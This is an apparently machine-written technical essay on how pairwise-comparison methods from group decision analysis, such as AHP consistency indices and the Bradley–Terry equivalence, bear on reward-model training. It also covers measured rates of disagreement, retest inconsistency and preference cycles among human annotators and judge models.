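# Learning from sparse and inconsistent human comparisons: what group decision methods offer reward modelling

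## How reward models and decision analysts use pairwise comparisons

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two things is better. Most people find it easier than putting a number on each thing, and two fields have built methods on it. Developers of language models ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train a network, called the reward model, to score responses in a way that reproduces those choices. Decision analysts ask a panel which of two suppliers or building sites is better, and by how much, then turn the answers into a weight for each option. In both fields, the answers may be too few or may contradict one another, and decision analysts have worked on both problems since the 1970s. Whatever their methods can offer reward modelling depends on the mathematical fact that the probability model behind most reward models holds if and only if the odds of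 people's choices meet the analysts' definition of consistency.

### Training a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

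The data come from annotators, who read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. A language model that does this job is called a judge model. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these records as ground truth because annotators work from instructions and under time pressure, two reasonable people may disagree, and a confident wrong answer may win. The records also contain little information. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of an annotator who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The record doesn't show how much weight the annotator gave to caution relative to brevity, or how the same person would choose between two longer answers.

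To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model then sets

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. A is chosen 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

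Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one record the loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693 nats (ln 2). The loss is 0.127 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.127 if it trails by 2. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change the model.

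The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The same network scores both responses, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on the data just once to avoid overfitting.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change them. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better in absolute terms. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream.

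### Training the language model on the scores

In the last step the developers look for a language model π that earns high scores without straying far from a frozen reference copy, π_ref. For each response y they maximise the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives to y, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from responses of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. The problem has an exact solution:

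π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Nobody can compute this directly, because it requires summing over every possible response. Developers approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the language model in small steps.

The exponential can turn small differences in reward into large differences in odds. If two responses differ by 0.5 points and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(5), or about 148. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the more general point that errors in combining people's preferences that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a language model optimises against it.

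Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the variant without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the language model. If π is the best language model for some reward, that reward must be β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons as in ordinary supervised learning. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO removes the reward model as a source of error but still converts pairs into single scores. Inconsistent comparisons are as much a problem for DPO as for the older method.

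### How decision analysts work

Multiple-attribute group decision making is the branch of decision analysis in which a small panel judges a short list of options on several attributes. In a typical case, a handful of hospital managers choose among three or four bidding suppliers by weighing cost against reliability. The best-known procedure is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s.

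The analyst first splits the decision into levels, with the goal at the top, the attributes below it and the options at the bottom. The panel members then compare the attributes in pairs by importance, and compare the options in pairs on each attribute. They answer in ratios, normally on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely better). The analyst enters the answers in a judgment matrix, a table whose entry for row i and column j is the strength of the preference for option i over option j. Suppose the panel compares suppliers X, Y and Z on cost:

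| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Every entry is positive, and the entry for Y against X is one divided by the entry for X against Y. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, define the matrix by these two properties alone. *Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons* (2026) explains that the theory behind AHP also treats each entry as a ratio of two unknown weights. Here, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce all the ratios.

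The matrix allows this because it is consistent. The panel judged X twice as good as Y, Y three times as good as Z, and X six times as good as Z, which matches 2 × 3. In general, a judgment matrix is consistent if the ratio of i to k always equals the ratio of i to j times the ratio of j to k. This is much stronger than transitivity, which requires only that X beat Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z. If the panel had answered 4 instead of 6, its preferences would still be transitive, but no weights would fit its answers exactly.

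Analysts have several ways to find weights that nearly fit in such cases. Saaty used the principal eigenvector of the matrix. A common alternative, logarithmic least squares, picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared differences between ln a(i,j) and ln(w(i)/w(j)), where a(i,j) is the matrix entry. With a complete matrix, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each row. For the panel that answered 4, this method gives weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, which imply ratios of 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58 instead of the panel's 2, 3 and 4. Each answer is off by the same factor, roughly 1.14, so the method spreads the inconsistency evenly. Saaty also proposed a consistency ratio with a cut-off above which the panel should revise its answers.

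The final step of AHP is a weighted sum. If cost is three times as important as reliability, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If suppliers X, Y and Z have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on reliability, then X's total is 0.75 × 0.6 for cost plus 0.25 × 0.2 for reliability, which is 0.5. The totals for Y and Z are 0.275 and 0.225.

Some analysts use degrees of preference instead of ratios. Krejčí, Fedrizzi and Stoklasa (2016) name both AHP and fuzzy preference relations as popular tools built on pairwise comparison. A fuzzy preference relation is a table of preference degrees between 0 and 1, in which 0.5 means indifference and the two entries for a pair add up to 1. A degree d corresponds to the ratio d/(1 − d), so 0.75 becomes 3. Only the multiplication rule matches Bradley–Terry, but some analysts who work with degrees use an additive rule instead, under which the degree for i over k equals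 the degree for i over j plus the degree for j over k, minus 0.5. If the degrees for i over j and j over k are both 0.7, the additive rule gives 0.9 for i over k, while the multiplication rule gives about 0.84. If both are 0.8, the additive rule gives 1.1, which is impossible because a degree cannot exceed 1.

### Why Bradley–Terry and consistency are the same condition

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), and the odds of B over C are exp(r(B) − r(C)). Their product is exp(r(A) − r(C)), the odds of A over C, so a table of these odds is a consistent judgment matrix.

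Conversely, choices with any consistent table of odds follow the Bradley–Terry model. We can give one option, C, a score r(C) of 0 and let the score of every other option be the logarithm of its odds against C. By consistency, the odds of A over B equal the odds of A over C times the odds of C over B, and that product is exp(r(A) − r(B)).

Hamilton and colleagues credit this route to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1955 proposed the "transitivity of odds" as a natural requirement and derived the model from it. The link to decision analysis came much later. In *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model* (2022), Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues knew of only a few earlier publications that compared the two families of methods. They proved that the equivalence also holds for incomplete tables in which the comparisons connect all the options and each compared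 pair has at least one vote in each direction. Bradley–Terry scores reproduce such data exactly if and only if the odds multiply to 1 around every closed loop of comparisons.

They also proved that Bradley–Terry, the eigenvector method and logarithmic least squares all return the same weights when the data are consistent. With inconsistent data, the weights differ. In one of their examples, four options have true scores of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75, so the fourth should carry a weight of 0.567. They lowered its winning rate against the third option from 73% to 53% and left the other five pairs unchanged. The fourth option's weight fell to 0.466 under Bradley–Terry, 0.484 under logarithmic least squares and 0.485 under the eigenvector method. All three methods kept the original order, and in this example the choice of method affected the weight much less than the altered comparison did.

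A single number measures the departure from consistency in three options. The cycle sum of A, B and C is the log-odds added up around the triad:

cycle sum = ln odds(A over B) + ln odds(B over C) + ln odds(C over A).

This sum is zero exactly when the triad is consistent, and its sign flips if the triad is traversed in the opposite direction. For the panel that answered 4, the sum is ln 2 + ln 3 − ln 4, about 0.41. In a complete table, checking every triad is enough, because any longer loop can be split into triads.

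A zero cycle sum means, as Hamilton and colleagues note, that the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as probable as its reverse. The votes can still form cycles. With three equally good responses and one vote per pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triads will be cyclic even though Bradley–Terry holds perfectly. The condition concerns the underlying probabilities, and a few votes are weak evidence about those.

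A ratio of 3 also means different things in the two fields. In decision analysis, it measures how strongly one panel member prefers X to Y, while in reward modelling it is the odds when three quarters of annotators choose A over B. If everyone slightly prefers A, panel members would give ratios barely above 1, but 100% of annotators would choose A. Formulas for judgment matrices apply to odds without change, but advice on handling a confused panel member may not apply to annotators who disagree with each other.

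### Three annotators and three responses

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. For example, three annotators might rank responses A, B and C differently. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

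| Pair | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 | 2 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 | 2 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 | 2 |

Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The odds around the triad multiply to 8, where consistency requires 1, and the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08. The contradiction appears only when the preferences are pooled into shares that don't record which annotator preferred what.

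A Bradley–Terry fit to these nine votes gives all three responses the same score. Hamilton and colleagues derive that, at the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A, B and C each won three of their six comparisons, which is what equal scores predict. More generally, when the number of comparisons between each pair is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on each option's total wins. Reversing the whole cycle, so that two of three votes favour B over A, C over B and A over C, therefore changes neither the totals nor the scores.

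The misfit raises the loss only slightly. With equal scores the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison, while a model that could predict two thirds for each majority would reach 0.637. The difference, about 0.057 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed shares (2/3, 1/3) and the prediction (1/2, 1/2). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising the logistic loss is the same as minimising this divergence between the labels and the predictions. A developer could not detect the misfit from the loss alone, since three annotators who tossed coins would also produce equal scores and a loss of 0.693. To tell the two situations apart, the developer would have to go back to the votes, group them into triads and compute the cycle sum.

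A real reward model shares its parameters across many thousands of prompts rather than fitting three free scores to three responses, so what it has learned elsewhere may well push A above B here. The cycle could also have disappeared if the annotators had given ratios, as an AHP panel does. Suppose each annotator rates neighbours in their ranking 2 to 1 and the top response 4 to 1 over the bottom one. The three ratios for A against B are then 2, 1/4 and 2. A common way to combine a panel's ratios in AHP is to take their geometric mean, which is 1 for this pair and for the other two. The combined matrix is perfectly consistent and gives a three-way tie.

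Equal scores look like a fair summary of a panel this symmetrical, but a fourth annotator who agrees with the first would break the symmetry. A would then have five wins, B four and C three, out of eight comparisons each. The Bradley–Terry scores would fall by 0.34 from A to B and again from B to C, putting A ahead of C by 0.69. That difference implies that A beats C two times in three, although the four annotators are split two against two on that pair. With β at 0.1, a language model trained to the optimum on these scores would multiply the odds of A against C by roughly 950.

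## How inconsistent human comparisons are

Preference data can be inconsistent in three ways. Two people may choose differently on the same pair of responses, one person may choose differently when shown the pair again a few days later, and choices on three pairs may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. None of these implies the others. For example, people who give the same answers every time can still disagree with each other, and each can repeat the same cycle. Researchers have often measured disagreement between people but have rarely asked the same person twice. Published cycle rates for people comparing AI responses are so scarce that the best estimate comes from a calculation about random error.

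### Disagreement between people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and marked one response as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences for about 12,000 pairs, treating a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

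A pair counted as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator gave a tie or a slight preference.

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Diverging pairs | Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 39% | 11% | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | 24% | 15% | 0.389 |

Kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. The quadratic version used here weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so when two annotators rate opposite responses "significantly better", their disagreement counts sixteen times as much as one between neighbouring answers. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 means that its weighted disagreement was 73% of the chance level, compared with 61% in HelpSteer2.

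The gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators were less reliable, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. If every annotator independently picked the more popular response 88% of the time, panels of four would split on 40% of pairs and panels of three on 32%. HelpSteer2's annotators also scored the responses separately instead of choosing between them. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excludes the samples with high disagreement, so a developer who measured disagreement in that release would probably get less than 24%.

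Human judgments are similarly inconsistent on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions with responses from several language models. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judgments were unanimous, leaving out the 38% on which people disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each, and a pair could have several causes. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Prompts that allowed more than one reading were a cause in 20% and 22% of pairs, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Zhang and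 colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But that conclusion depends on their own reading of the examples, and the three labellers agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They also had no repeat judgments, so they could not check whether an annotator who dissented would do so again.

### The same person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few retests of people's choices between AI responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model had written both answers, but had access to personal facts about the participant for only one. Participants chose among five judgments, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.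 They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) for choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for "slightly better". Because agreement was low for slight preferences, the researchers kept only clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

A sample of 75 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave all the answers. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

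Participants expressed a preference the first time in all 75 comparisons, so answering "about the same" the second time seems to count as changing sides. Ties made up 18% of judgments in the main study. If they were as common in the retest, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changes, and participants would have reversed their preference in only about one comparison in seven. The researchers had also selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, which may have made the choices easier than usual.

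There is more evidence on ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used datasets. They found two datasets in which people had rated identical or similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people rated responses, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

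In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the share was 240 of 673 (35.7%). That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven prompt pairs behind it, one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

An annotator who has become stricter may lower both scores in a pair and still prefer the same response. Even so, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, a difference that random scatter would not produce. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

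People can be much more consistent on other questions. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.445, so they disagreed with each other far more than with themselves. However, agreement to within one point is a lenient test, and annotators rating similarity don't have to decide which response is better.

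### What random error predicts

Random error produces cycles even in someone with a perfectly transitive ranking. Suppose a person ranks three responses A, B, C in that order, but picks the wrong response with probability e on each pair, independently of the other pairs. A cycle can arise in two ways. In one, the person gets A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e. In the other, they get A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding the two gives

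P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

In a retest, the person gives the same answer if they are right both times or wrong both times:

P(same answer) = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

The predicted cycle rate is therefore half the rate at which people change their answers.

| Error rate per pair | Retest agreement | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 82% | 9% |
| 20% | 68% | 16% |
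| 30% | 58% | 21% |
| 50% (coin-flipping) | 50% | 25% |

The 68% agreement in the retest study corresponds to an error rate of 20%, at which we would expect cycles in 16% of triads. The confidence interval for agreement gives cycle rates of about 11% to 22%. If many of the changed answers were moves to a tie, the expected rate for forced choices would be lower. A cycle rate of 16% in human data would therefore not be evidence of cyclic preferences. This calculation does not settle whether cycles beyond that baseline reflect real preferences.

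An error rate of 20% would also make people with identical tastes disagree often. Four such annotators would all choose the same response on only 41% of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and would split on the other 59%. MultiPref's 39% is lower, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 39% leaves out pairs with only slight preferences. Random error could in principle account for all the disagreement in MultiPref, and only repeat judgments could show how much of it is taste.

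The calculation assumes the same error rate on every pair. In practice, people probably make more errors on close pairs, as the lower agreement on slight preferences suggests. If the error rates are a for A–B, b for B–C and c for A–C, the formula becomes

P(cycle) = (1 − a)(1 − b)c + ab(1 − c).

The Bradley–Terry model implies such differences, because A and C are further apart than either is from B. If the three scores are equally spaced, about 1.05 points apart, a person chooses the lower-scored response 26% of the time when comparing neighbours and 11% of the time when comparing A with C. The average retest agreement is still 68%, but the cycle rate is 12% instead of 16%.

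Harder close pairs don't always lower the cycle rate. If the person never gets A–C wrong but errs 40% of the time on each of the other two pairs, retest agreement averages 68% and the cycle rate is again 16%. Differences in difficulty matter only within a triad. If some triads are harder than others but the three pairs in each are equally hard, the cycle rate is still half the rate of changed answers. For example, if people flip coins on half of the triads and make no errors on the rest, they agree with themselves 75% of the time and form cycles in 12.5% of triads.

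Independence is a stronger assumption. A person who remembers an earlier choice or repeats a mistake will agree with themselves more often than the formula predicts for a given number of cycles. The three comparisons in a triad may also come from three different annotators. Their differences in taste then add to the error rate, so retesting individuals will underestimate the number of cycles.

### Measured cycles in human choices

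If someone has compared every pair in a set, counting the cycles takes only the number of wins for each option. Every transitive triad has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with s wins fills that role in s(s − 1)/2 triads, so for n options

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options.

If one of four responses wins all three of its comparisons and the others win one each, there is 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) trace this count to the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Babington Smith, and divide it by the number of triads to get a cycle rate. Perception researchers use it routinely. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), for example, uses it to check each participant's judgments of which of two colours looked closer. The study notes that participants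 can agree closely with each other and still form cycles if they all form the same ones.

Sparse data are harder to check for cycles, because a triad is testable only if people have compared all three pairs. If annotators compare a random 10% of the pairs, only about one triad in a thousand is complete. Pokharel and colleagues show that the cycle rate among those triads is still an unbiased estimate. However, a precise estimate requires a large dataset.

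The closest figure we have to a human cycle rate comes from research on search engines. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) had crowd workers compare documents by their relevance to a query. When the workers had to choose one document, at least 96% of triples were transitive, so at most 4% were cycles. According to Hui and Berberich, earlier studies had found that trained judges' preferences were transitive, but nobody had established whether the same was true of crowd workers.

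Their 4% cycle rate describes the combined judgments of several workers, and combining votes removes a lot of random error. If each result were the majority of three votes, that rate could come from individuals who err on 12% of pairs and form cycles in 11% of triads. People may also agree more about relevance to a query than about which chatbot response is better.

Allowing ties makes random answers more likely to fail a test of transitivity. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, counts 27 possible sets of answers for three options when ties are allowed, of which only 13 are transitive. A person answering at random would therefore fail 52% of the time, against 25% when forced to choose. Only two of the 14 intransitive sets are full cycles. The others include cases where someone finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C, as may happen when two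 small differences add up to a noticeable one. Amidei suggests that the difference in chance failure rates may explain why Hui and Berberich judged forced choices to be transitive but not choices that allowed ties.

Papers on reward models often take cycles in human preferences for granted. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for instance, describes cyclic patterns as "often present in heterogeneous human feedback". To support this, it cites a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky and a 2024 paper by Munos and colleagues, but gives no measured rate.

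*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs a dataset of cyclic preferences from responses rated on several criteria. It selects triads in which, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. The resulting sets contain 216 to 363 examples and can test whether a reward model is able to represent a cycle, but they don't measure how often people produce one. Amidei would not count such a cycle as inconsistency, because the criterion changes between comparisons, and warns that annotators may switch criteria in the same way when asked to judge something vague such as overall quality.

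Some human preference data cannot contain cycles because researchers derived the preferences from scores. In SHP-2, a large collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, a comment counts as preferred to another if it was written later and still has a higher score. A cycle would therefore require a comment to score higher than itself. An individual annotator's preferences in HelpSteer2 are transitive for the same reason.

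### Measured cycles in judge models

Judge models are easier to test than people because a researcher can have them compare every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, largely from SHP-2, but reported cycle rates only for judge models. GPT-4o formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

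These percentages may exclude some triads. Jahan and colleagues class a triad as "not testable" if B, the middle option in their chain, wins both of its comparisons. B is as likely as A or C to win both, so nearly a third of triads would be untestable, all of them transitive. If the percentages exclude these triads, the three rates would be about 3%, 8% and 11% of all triads, and a judge choosing at random would score 33% on their measure instead of 25%.

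In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), two Llama-3 models compared responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, with the order of presentation varied to limit position bias. The 8-billion-parameter model was intransitive in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.6%. When the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%, which fits Amidei's warning about vague criteria.

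Close options are harder for judge models too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge compared responses from groups of three language models. One group had widely spread leaderboard win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7%, while another had rates close together, at 26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%. Pokharel and colleagues summarise the finding as more intransitivity among options of similar quality.

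Most of these rates are below the 16% predicted for people, but this doesn't show that judge models are more consistent. The prediction is based on ten people's repeat answers on a different task, and the formula behind it fails for a judge model that makes the same errors on every run. Pokharel and colleagues had judge models compare homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Llama formed the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

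## The view that inconsistency is error to be measured and corrected

Decision analysts usually treat an inconsistent judgment matrix as a sign of mistakes. Brunelli (2016), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, considers it desirable for indirect comparisons to support each direct one. If the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C doesn't equal the ratio of A to C, at least one of the three answers must be wrong. Kułakowski and Talaga (2019), in *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices*, suggest that an expert who produces a highly inconsistent matrix may have been inattentive, distracted or lacking in knowledge. They report that most researchers agree that rankings from such matrices are unreliable.

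The view is attractive because it lets an analyst detect mistakes without knowing the right answers, such as the correct weights for suppliers or chatbot responses. The analyst only has to multiply the ratios among three items to check whether they agree. Passing this check does not show that the judgements are correct, since a judge who always prefers the longer response will be perfectly transitive and often wrong. How closely consistency tracks accuracy is a separate empirical question.

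The answer scale forces even careful judges into some inconsistencies. Four options can produce 24,137,569 different matrices on Saaty's scale, and *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that only 343 of them are consistent. A judge who thinks A is six times as good as B, and B six times as good as C, would have to answer 36 for A against C to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9. Analysts therefore need to measure how far a matrix is from consistency and decide how much inconsistency to tolerate.

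### Consistency indices

Saaty's index uses the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of weights, multiplied by the matrix, comes out as λ times itself. In a consistent matrix with n options, the true weights do this with λ = n, because each row of the product adds up n copies of the same weight. Saaty proved that any inconsistency pushes the largest eigenvalue above n, and defined

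consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1),

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index.

The random index is the average consistency index of matrices filled at random from Saaty's scale. It is 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.49 for ten. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio near 1 is typical of random answers. Under Saaty's rule, a matrix is acceptable if its ratio is at most 0.1.

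The three annotators who each rank A, B and C differently produce odds of 2 around the cycle, which give this matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 3.5, so multiplying the matrix by three equal weights returns 3.5 times those weights, and the largest eigenvalue is 3.5. The consistency index is (3.5 − 3)/2 = 0.25, and the consistency ratio is 0.25/0.58, or about 0.43, which is more than four times Saaty's limit.

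With three options the index depends only on the cycle sum, written s below. Changing the units in which we measure each option's weight leaves the eigenvalues alone, and we can choose units that spread the inconsistency evenly, so that the odds at each step around the triad are exp(s/3). Each row then adds up to 1 + exp(s/3) + exp(−s/3). Since cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x), the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 2 cosh(s/3), and

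consistency index for one triad = cosh(s/3) − 1.

For the three annotators, s is 3 ln 2, and cosh(ln 2) is 1.25, which again gives 0.25. Saaty's limit corresponds to a cycle sum of about 1.02, so the direct comparison of two options may differ from the indirect one by a factor of up to 2.76.

Gordon Crawford and Cindy Williams proposed the geometric consistency index in 1985, for use with logarithmic least squares. For each pair, the analyst divides the judge's answer a(i,j) by the ratio of the fitted weights, which gives the error factor e(i,j) = a(i,j) × w(j)/w(i). The index is

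2 / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) × the sum of (ln e(i,j))² over all pairs.

In a single triad each answer is off by a third of the cycle sum, so the index is s²/3. In a complete matrix of any size, it is a third of the average squared cycle sum over all triads. *Geometric mean method for judgement matrices* (2014) gives the limits that Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez derived from Saaty's rule. They are about 0.31 for three options, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more. (The paper prints them ten times too small, but then accepts a matrix that scores 0.27.)

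Waldemar Koczkodaj's index for a matrix is the score of its most inconsistent triad. A triad's score is 1 − exp(−|s|), which comes from dividing the smaller of the direct and indirect ratios by the larger and subtracting the result from 1. Koczkodaj's limit of 1/3 allows the two ratios to differ by a factor of up to 1.5.

Kendall and Babington Smith's count of cyclic triads ignores the strength of preferences. Analysts often rescale it to a coefficient of 1 − (cyclic triads / largest possible number of cyclic triads). For n options, the largest possible number is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even, so five options can form at most five cyclic triads.

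The table compares the three annotators with the panel that gave ratios of 2, 3 and 4 for suppliers X, Y and Z.

| | Cycle sum | Saaty's ratio | Geometric index | Koczkodaj's index | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel answering 2, 3 and 4 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 0.055 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Three annotators, odds of 2 around the cycle | 2.08 | 0.43 | 1.44 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Limit | | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.333 | |

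The annotators' triad is far over the limit on every index. The panel passes Saaty's test easily but is exactly at Koczkodaj's limit.

### Asking the judge again

When the ratio is too high, Saaty's advice is to repeat the comparisons. Analysts can often narrow the request to one or two pairs. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Prusak (2019), in *New inconsistency indicators for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices*, use a matrix that shows how, here with the options named P, Q, R and S:

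| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| Q | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| S | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue is 4.677, so the consistency ratio is 0.25. Logarithmic least squares gives weights of 0.21, 0.26, 0.07 and 0.46. The analyst compares each answer with the ratio of the fitted weights. The largest error, a factor of 2.7, is in the comparison of P with S. The judge rated S six times as good as P, while the fitted weights make it 2.2 times as good.

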